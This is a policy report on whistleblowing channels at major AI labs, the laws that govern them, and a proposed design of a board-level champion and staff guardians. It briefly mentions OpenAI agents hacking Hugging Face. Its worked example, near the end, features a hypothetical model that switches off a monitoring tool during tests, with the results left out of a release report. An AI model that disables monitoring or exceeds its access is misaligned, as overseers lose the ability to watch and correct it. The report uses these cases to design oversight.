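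Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, the same month that Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported it was about to do so. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) pointed out that the policy covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic covered other misconduct and breaches of law in policies it had not published.

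The channel is therefore narrower than OpenAI's. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described three ways for staff to report safety concerns:

- an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services
- a general forum for suggesting safety improvements
- an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

If a researcher thinks a test met the policy but was still too easy, the forum seems to be the place to raise that concern. Anthropic does not describe the forum as anonymous.

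Anthropic staff originally reported breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about Kaplan went to the company's president. Both were founders, so the president had little independence from Kaplan. The policy, as revised in 2026, lets staff choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

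The officer is still an awkward person to receive ordinary reports, because the officer also approves the development and release of models and, with the chief executive, makes the final judgement on whether Anthropic has assessed the risks properly. A researcher who reports a rushed assessment may be reporting it to one of the two people who approved it. The researcher can go to the other executive, but that person may answer to the chief executive. The Responsible Scaling Policy guarantees a board-level recipient only for reports about the officer. A complaint that the officer and the chief executive both approved a bad assessment should qualify, but a complaint about the chief executive alone might not.

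Anthropic has made firmer promises than OpenAI about what happens after someone raises a concern. It promises to investigate promptly, document each report and the findings, and protect the person from retaliation. Its board gets an update every quarter on all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate, whereas banks have to report to their boards only once a year. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it tells the board promptly. But a concern about a model due for release in three weeks could still reach the directors too late, because Anthropic doesn't have to tell them promptly until it has decided that the concern is justified.

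About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside organisation to review whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in the policy. Anthropic limits the review to procedure, so the reviewers could check whether the quarterly updates took place but would not examine whether an investigator had reached the right answer.

According to Anthropic (2026), an update to its reporting policy, released internally in February 2026 and posted in March, added more channels and a way for staff who don't yet have a definite allegation to ask informally about possible breaches. This is the nearest published equivalent at either lab to the conversations in which guardians help people work out what is worrying them, although it too covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy.

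Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, in ways that could discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. The promise covers former employees and job candidates. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign such an agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It later said in response to a survey that it no longer had such clauses, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

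How far a director can restrain Anthropic's leaders depends partly on who chose that director. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed its shares in November 2026, but that an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board. A director appointed by the trust would be better placed to hear a complaint about a founder than one chosen by the founders. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify which kind of director receives reports.

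### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: mostly unpublished arrangements

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades AI labs on safety. In late 2025 it asked them about their whistleblowing arrangements. It published answers from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none from Meta. The answers are the companies' own descriptions, and in most cases outsiders cannot compare them with a published policy.

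On paper, Google DeepMind's arrangements are the strongest of the four. It said that staff can report to a board member or board committee, a dedicated ethics or whistleblowing officer, or an independent outsider. It also said that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, staff can go to senior leaders, the board or regulators. But the public document it pointed to was Google's general code of conduct. It described the policies behind that code as internal, so people deciding whether to work at DeepMind can't read them, though its researchers may be able to.

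Google also warrants some caution. AIWI's *AI Companies* page, which rates the labs' openness, cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three. That result is for Google as a whole, not the AI lab it owns.

xAI reported a much narrower system. Its unpublished policy covered only breaches of laws and regulations. Staff could report to a manager, the legal department, HR or a public authority, and the company set no deadlines. An engineer with an alarming test result that broke no law would fall outside the policy. xAI has separately stated that its employees have protection when they warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety, as the Future of Life Institute noted.

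The institute found that Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but it could not find a public copy of that policy. The code forbids retaliation and describes how Meta investigates reports and the channels for making them, including an online integrity line. Transformer asked Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies, but neither replied.

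The survey also asked who had primary responsibility for overseeing whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each named the board or its audit committee, the compliance or legal department, and HR. xAI named compliance or legal. The published table has no answer from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore described the kind of shared responsibility that the British banking commission wanted to end.

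When asked about independence, all four companies chose the most favourable answer, which was that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. xAI chose it even though it listed no one on the board as a recipient of reports. It is therefore hard to distinguish strong systems from weak ones by these answers.

OpenAI told the institute that staff could report to a board member or board committee, but the policy it published a few weeks later, in January 2026, includes neither in its lists of people to approach. An employee who relied on the policy would not know that this route existed.

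The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) graded eight companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 10 for protecting people who report breaches of the company's own safety commitments, and the other five scored zero. On reports that a company had misled regulators, outside evaluators or the public, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 8 and OpenAI scored zero. OpenAI's 2026 policy still does not include misleading these groups among its examples, though it invites reports of unlisted misconduct. The scores depend partly on how fully companies answered questions, and they measure what a policy covers, not how the company treats people who use it.

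### What the law requires of internal channels

California has the most specific rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. AIWI's assessment of OpenAI sets out the main duties. A company must send whoever made the report monthly updates during the investigation. It must report on these disclosures to its officers and directors every quarter, and tell employees about their rights each year unless it displays a notice of them at all times. It must also handle allegations against senior leaders separately.

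The statute bars sending the quarterly reports to an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing. This rule would have stopped Barclays from sending Staley a monthly whistleblowing report that listed the letters about him. But it does not give the person who complains a director to talk to, or remove the accused leader from decisions about the case.

AIWI could not find these four commitments in OpenAI's policy. The law applies to OpenAI whether or not the policy repeats it, but employees who know only the policy would not know to expect monthly updates. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board match the statutory timetable. However, Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, and its description of the anonymous channel mentions only a different document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It is unclear whether staff can also use the channel to report a breach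 of the framework.

SB 53 goes further than the FCA's rules on feedback and on how often directors hear about cases. The FCA requires banks to give feedback only where it is "feasible and appropriate". But SB 53 is much narrower in scope, as it deals only with catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act itself, and protects only "covered employees", whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem may not qualify. AIWI thought OpenAI was probably treating all its staff as covered, because the company's policy does not restrict who may use the anonymous line. The Act also has no equivalent of the FCA's champion, so no single director has to answer for the channel.

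New York's general whistleblower law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it does not require employers to set up an internal channel. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee of a listed company to have a procedure for confidential, anonymous employee complaints, but only about accounting and auditing. This requirement now applies to Anthropic as well as Alphabet and Meta. Congress has been considering an AI Whistleblower Protection Act since May 2025, but it was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

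Existing federal law can make it riskier to report internally first. AIWI points to a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report breaches of securities law, does not cover those who have told their employer but not the Securities and Exchange Commission. AIWI therefore advises AI workers to see an independent lawyer before they raise anything serious.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a designated person. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 makes employers with at least 50 workers set up an internal reporting channel and name an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. Transformer reported that the EU opened its own tool for confidential reports in late 2025.

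The appendix to OpenAI's policy shows the effect. In EU countries where it has 50 or more employees, OpenAI names Compliance as the impartial function and promises to arrange a meeting within a reasonable time for anyone who asks. It also promises not to reveal the person's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The policy makes neither promise to employees in San Francisco.

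### The dismissals at OpenAI and the limits of protection

Under OpenAI's policy, staff can go to any public authority, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company. The policy does not protect conversations with private safety organisations, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. This limit became a practical concern around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

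OpenAI said the staff it fired had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI had not identified the organisation or the material.

The researchers reject the accusation. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes them as saying they did not believe they had gone outside "the mandates of our jobs" in dealing with external parties. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he had heard that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch, who leads AIWI, is not a neutral observer. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's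 commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes. The public evidence is not enough to show who is right.

Even if the researchers' account is accurate, they may have little legal protection. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as saying that Californian law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one.

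OpenAI had overstated its policy's protections to the Future of Life Institute. The institute asked whether the policy protected people who went outside the company when internal channels failed, and gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outsiders. OpenAI chose "full" protection, which was inaccurate, and added an accurate note that the policy specifically protected disclosures to government agencies.

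The boundary is hard for safety staff to see because talking to outsiders is often part of their job. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which evaluates AI models, when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and left them "guessing where the line is". They have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a staff survey that would confirm it. They addressed the letter to, among others, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, the two bodies to which Compliance can escalate a safety concern.

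None of these accounts mentions a report to the Integrity Line, so the case does not show how OpenAI treats people who use it. Colleagues may not make that distinction when they decide whether to speak up.

### How the labs compare with the two UK roles

AIWI found that no major AI company publishes figures on how often staff use these channels or what happens to those who do, though Anthropic once shared some informally for a review with METR. By comparison, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

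There is little evidence on whether staff trust these systems. AIWI interviewed current and former AI workers and reported that a large share did not know about or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people it heard from, and those willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be warier than their colleagues.

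In the table, "says" marks something a company told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 but has not set out in a published policy. The table leaves out the duties under SB 53, which apply regardless of what a company has published.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named board member responsible | None named; says the board or its audit committee shares responsibility | None named | None named; says the board or its audit committee shares responsibility | Unknown | None named; says compliance or legal is responsible |
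| Named person staff can meet | No; Compliance will meet staff in the EU on request | Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports but also approves releases | Says it has a dedicated officer; name unknown | Unknown | Unknown; says staff can go to a manager, legal or HR |
| Protected time for the role | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Route around the chief executive | None in the policy; says staff can go to the board | Board member for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer; unknown for the chief executive | Says staff can go to the board | Unknown | Unknown; says it can investigate senior managers independently |
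| Regular report to the board | None promised in the policy | Quarterly, on possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Published figures | None | None regularly | None | None | None |
| Outside check on the system | Unknown | Roughly yearly review of the Responsible Scaling Policy's main procedures | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

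## A worked design for an AI lab

A whistleblowers' champion and guardians could fill several of the gaps at these labs, but British officials designed the two roles for very different employers. A lab would have to adapt them, and for some purposes give them more power than they have in Britain.

### How a lab differs from a bank or a hospital

Directors in financial services, the NHS and AI labs all depend on executives for information. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) points out that the people who build a model at an AI lab often test it too, so they have a reason to play down a worrying result.

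Concerns raised at an AI lab are harder to settle than those raised at a bank. If a bank has skipped its checks on borrowers, an investigator can count the missing forms. At a lab, two competent researchers can read the same test result and disagree about whether the model will eventually hurt anyone. A guardian can't decide which researcher is right, but can find out whether the people approving the release saw the result and why they went ahead.

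Labs also differ in their need for secrecy. A lab's test results might show an outsider how to misuse a model or help a competitor catch up. Transformer described executives' fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. This is partly a reason to have guardians, because staff can confide in someone inside the company without the information leaving it, as Schuett points out about internal auditors.

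Staff at a lab may also have far more to lose. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in shares or similar awards. Colleagues hold the same shares, so an engineer whose concern delays a launch may cost the whole team money. US employers can dismiss most staff without giving a reason, and a dismissed engineer on a work visa may have to leave the country.

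The champion would have less support at a lab than at a bank. Some founders control enough votes to replace their company's directors. Financial regulators can reject a bank's choice of senior manager, but no regulator approves the directors of an AI lab. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk unless someone has broken the law. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, though the whistleblower can also sue. A lab may also decide on a release within days, far faster than the FCA closes a case.

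### What others have proposed

Nobody appears to have proposed either UK role by name for AI labs, so the case for them rests on analogy. Some proposals include parts of these roles. *Call on AI Companies*, from AIWI's campaign for labs to publish their policies, quotes a group of current and former AI employees who asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Ganz and Koch want the internal channel to be independent of executives and lawyers. Ideally, the board would be in charge of it and staff could report to the board directly. *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs* suggests labs borrow from the Senior Managers Regime when defining senior roles.

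Schuett's proposal is the closest to a guardian. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the internal auditors, who report to the board rather than to managers. They would take the case to the directors and advise the engineer on what else to do.

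But auditors can't credibly audit a speak-up system they run themselves, and Schuett warns that few people know both auditing and AI. The design below therefore has guardians handle the casework and auditors inspect it.

### A director who can pause a release

Suppose a lab in California has 4,000 staff, including long-term contractors. Its founder is the chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, but most of the directors come from outside the company.

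The board makes one of these outside directors its champion for a fixed three-year term. The other non-executives choose the champion, and the founder has no vote on the board's decision. The champion gets a fixed cash fee for an assumed 30 days' work a year. A second non-executive takes over if the champion is away or a concern is about the champion.

The champion has two powers that the FCA's rules do not give to a bank's champion. The first is to postpone any release once, for up to seven days, while someone examines a concern. The board would have to grant this power in writing beforehand. After seven days, only the non-executives as a group can extend the delay.

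Executives will object that competitors won't wait. Schuett accepts that internal auditors could delay a release by weeks or months, but replies that rushing can also lose money. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That was an embarrassment rather than a safety failure, so it is little evidence of how often a delay would save more money than it lost. The better answer is to limit the time lost. A lab can tolerate losing a week occasionally, and the champion must give the board written reasons each time.

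The second power protects the person who spoke up. For a year afterwards, nobody may dismiss them, demote them or cancel their shares without the champion's approval. Ganz and Koch recommend a law that presumes retaliation if an employer takes such action within 90 days. A lab can adopt a longer period voluntarily. It should also keep the person employed while the champion decides, because losing the job could mean losing a visa.

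### Guardians who can read the records

The lab advertises inside and outside the company for two full-time guardians. The champion chairs the selection panel, which includes two members elected by staff. One guardian has experience of handling staff concerns, and the other has worked in AI research. Each has a four-year contract and receives a salary but no shares. Only the champion can discipline or dismiss them, or change their pay.

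These terms are meant to prevent capture by management. Schuett notes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and guardians would face the same pressure. A guardian who hopes for a senior job at the lab may still be lenient with its leaders, so the contract should bar guardians from taking another post there for two years after leaving the role.

Guardians can read test records, drafts of release reports and the papers sent to the executives who approve a release, all without a manager's permission. They read this material on the lab's own systems, and the champion can see a log of what they opened. They have no access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) because their role doesn't require it.

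*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment by OpenAI to let employees request a summary of test results, with some limits for sensitive information. This is useful, but access to the original records also matters, because a team that has left a result out of its report may well have left it out of the summary too.

For technical help, the guardians can call on six researchers from different parts of the lab, each of whom has agreed to spend up to five days on a case. Nobody reviews a model they worked on. Two outside experts are also on call. The lab clears them to see confidential material when it appoints them, because there would be no time to do so in the week before a launch.

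The guardians also need written authority to establish the facts of a concern. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to a colleague if that colleague has authority over them, or is another covered employee with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. An NHS-style guardian who only passes concerns on might not qualify. Ganz and Koch also warn that employers may argue that a safety researcher who reported a risk was merely doing their job. A dated record of the conversation with a guardian would make that argument harder to sustain.

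The lab sets these deadlines:

- A guardian replies to every message within one working day.
- If a concern affects a release due within 30 days, the guardian tells the champion the same day, and technical reviewers give a first opinion within three working days.
- In all other cases, the person gets an update at least once a month.

Every quarter a guardian presents a report to the board in person, and the executives leave for part of the discussion. Nobody named in a case sees the section of the report about that case.

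The lab's legal and compliance teams may reasonably question the need for another place to complain. Guardians would duplicate their work if they investigated fraud or harassment, so Compliance keeps those investigations. Each case has one investigator and one shared record.

Parkinson (2024), in *Turning data into intelligence*, analysed why people contact the outside guardians of The Guardian Service. Thirty-seven per cent gave impartial support as a main reason, and in about half of cases people had found that nobody listened or expected that nobody would. Parkinson is a director of the company that sells this service, but the figures suggest that many people contact a guardian because other channels have failed them.

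### An outside adviser

The champion hires a law firm or specialist company as the outside adviser, on a fixed three-year contract. The adviser answers calls at night and on weekends, helps the guardians when they are overloaded, advises the champion independently of the lab's lawyers, and finds investigators for any case against a senior leader. If the lab ends the contract early, the adviser may tell the staff.

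The lab's internal auditors, not the adviser, audit the system once a year by examining the original records of 15 closed cases. If the lab has no internal auditors, a firm other than the adviser's does the audit.

### How many guardian hours the lab needs

At the rates in two sources, the lab's 4,000 staff would bring roughly 53 to 90 cases a year. The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) reports that guardians at NHS trusts received 33,609 cases in 2025/26, or about 22 per 1,000 for a workforce of about 1.5 million. Parkinson counted 2,665 cases in 2023/24 among clients with over 200,000 workers, or about 13 per 1,000.

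The table assumes 80 cases. In Parkinson's data, the guardian did not need to escalate 56% of cases, so 45 of the 80 are conversations that go no further. Another ten, or 12.5%, are about the safety of a model. That share is between the shares of cases about patient safety in Parkinson's data (9%) and among all guardians (17.5%). Neither source gives hours per case, so the hours below are all assumptions.

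| Work | Assumed amount in a year | Assumed hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that go no further | 45 | 5 | 225 |
| Workplace and policy concerns that a guardian takes up | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| Concerns about a model or its release | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Checks on how people are being treated 6 and 18 months later | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Visiting teams and training staff | 45 weeks | 10 | 450 |
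| Reports to the board | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| Guardians' own training and support | 2 people | 60 | 120 |
| Total | | | 2,155 |

If a full-time guardian works 1,600 hours a year after holidays and sickness (another assumption), the lab needs 1.35 guardians. Two would have about 1,000 hours a year to spare between them.

They would probably need those hours, because concerns will cluster around launches. Suppose 20 of the 80 cases arrive in the four weeks before a major release. With the same mix of cases, those 20 would take about 330 hours. Two guardians working 37.5 hours a week have only 300 hours in that time for all their work, so the adviser would have to take some of the cases.

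The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With 160 cases a year, and 120 hours for each concern about a model, the total rises to about 4,800 hours, enough work for three guardians. Many NHS boards badly underestimated demand, so the lab should have its guardians log their hours and redo the calculation after six months.

### An omitted test result, day by day

An engineer on the lab's testing team gave a new model the same task 200 times. In seven of those runs, the model switched off a monitoring tool to finish sooner. In its draft report for the release, the team states that no test found any interference with monitoring. The engineer's manager told her that the test setup was faulty and the seven runs didn't count. She doesn't know whether the executives on the release committee have heard about them. It is Monday, and the release is due in ten days.

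She messages a guardian, and they meet that afternoon. Only four people saw the runs, so the guardian warns her that colleagues may guess who spoke up. They agree that the guardian will ask about every result the team excluded, so that it is less obvious which one prompted the question.

A sympathetic guardian could do harm at this point by persuading the engineer that the matter is being dealt with, so that she goes to the authorities too late. AIWI cites research which found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous, because most people try it first. *Call on AI Companies* cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who won awards had first reported inside their company. But the engineer shouldn't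 have to rely on the guardian alone, so the guardian gives her a page with contact details for the attorney general and federal agencies, and a written statement that she need not wait for the lab before contacting them. The lab also pays for her first three hours with an independent lawyer of her choice. That evening the guardian tells the champion about the case.

On Tuesday the guardian reads the test records and finds the seven runs, which are missing from the draft report and the committee's papers. The guardian now knows that the team left them out, but not whether the team was right to do so.

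On Wednesday the guardian asks the manager to explain each exclusion in writing. A researcher from another team and one of the outside experts start examining the records. By Thursday they have found that the setup was indeed faulty, but the fault affected only four of the seven runs. They recommend repeating the test 200 times with the fault corrected, which will take the weekend.

On Friday the champion asks the executive in charge of the release to order the new test, and she agrees. If she had refused, the champion could have postponed the release. The guardian tells the engineer what will happen next.

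By Monday the model has switched off the monitoring tool in two of the 200 new runs, and the fault can't explain either one. On Tuesday the manager argues that a rate of 1% is acceptable because the lab has other monitoring tools, but the outside expert disagrees. The guardian sends the committee both sets of results, with a page from the manager and a page from the expert, and doesn't try to settle the argument.

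On Wednesday the committee decides to add the results to the report and postpone the release by four days so that engineers can install a second monitoring tool. It records its reasons. On Thursday, the original release date, the guardian explains the decision to the engineer, who would have preferred a longer delay and can still go to the authorities.

The original statement might have broken the law if the lab had published it. According to LawAI, SB 53 bans large developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report a violation to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it happened. It is uncertain whether these seven runs would have been serious enough for the ban to apply.

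The example is kind to the design, because the records survived and the executive cooperated.

### The same concern about the chief executive

If the manager told the engineer that the chief executive had ordered the team to leave out the seven runs, the guardian immediately excludes the manager and the chief executive from all information about the case. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the exclusion in SB 53 covers only the quarterly summaries. Those come too late for a release ten days away.

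On Monday evening the guardian calls the champion and the outside adviser, but not Compliance, because its head reports to the chief executive. The champion writes to the head of security, instructing them to preserve all records of the release and reminding them that nobody may search for the source of a concern without the champion's written approval. Barclays lacked this safeguard in practice.

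On Tuesday the guardian finds the missing runs, as before, and also a message from the chief executive telling the manager to "stick to results we're sure of". The message could be an order to hide bad news or ordinary advice about writing a report.

Outside lawyers might need months to find out which it was, but reviewers can determine in days whether the report is complete, so the champion splits the case. The adviser chooses the lawyers who investigate the chief executive, while the technical reviewers examine the runs on the same timetable as before. The release committee answers to the chief executive, so the non-executives take over its decision.

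The champion must also choose when to tell the chief executive. Telling them early would give them more opportunity to influence witnesses, but the lab can't repeat the test over the weekend without people noticing. The champion waits until Thursday, when the records are safe and the reviewers have reported, then tells the chief executive that the non-executives will decide on the release and that it will be delayed by at least seven days. The non-executives now have two weeks to get the new results and hear from both sides, including the chief executive.

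The founder might respond by using shareholder votes to remove the champion. The lab's internal rules probably couldn't prevent this, but they can make it hard to do quietly. The deputy takes over the case, the adviser tells the other directors and the staff about the removal, and the guardian advises the engineer to speak to her lawyer about going to the authorities at once. But with no regulator to step in, a founder willing to accept the bad publicity could still release the model.

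### One role without the other

If the lab had only the champion, the engineer would have to write to a director she had probably never met about runs her manager had dismissed, and she might well decide not to. If she did write, the champion would have the authority to stop the release but no staff to read the test records. The obvious person to ask would be the head of testing, who might guess who had raised the concern and would be defending the team's work. This arrangement works better when the accusation is against the chief executive, because an outside director can at least hire lawyers and call the other non-executives.

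In a lab with only guardians, they would hear about the runs on Monday and find the gap in the report by Tuesday. If the executives agreed to repeat the test, the case would probably end as it did in the first version. If the executives refused, the guardians could only keep asking while the release date approached. They would be in a worse position if the concern was about the chief executive, who would control their pay and could dismiss them.

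For most concerns, leaving out the guardians would do more harm than leaving out the champion, because a director can't act on something that nobody reports. But leaving out the champion would save a lab very little, since it already has non-executive directors and the role adds about 30 days of work a year for one of them.
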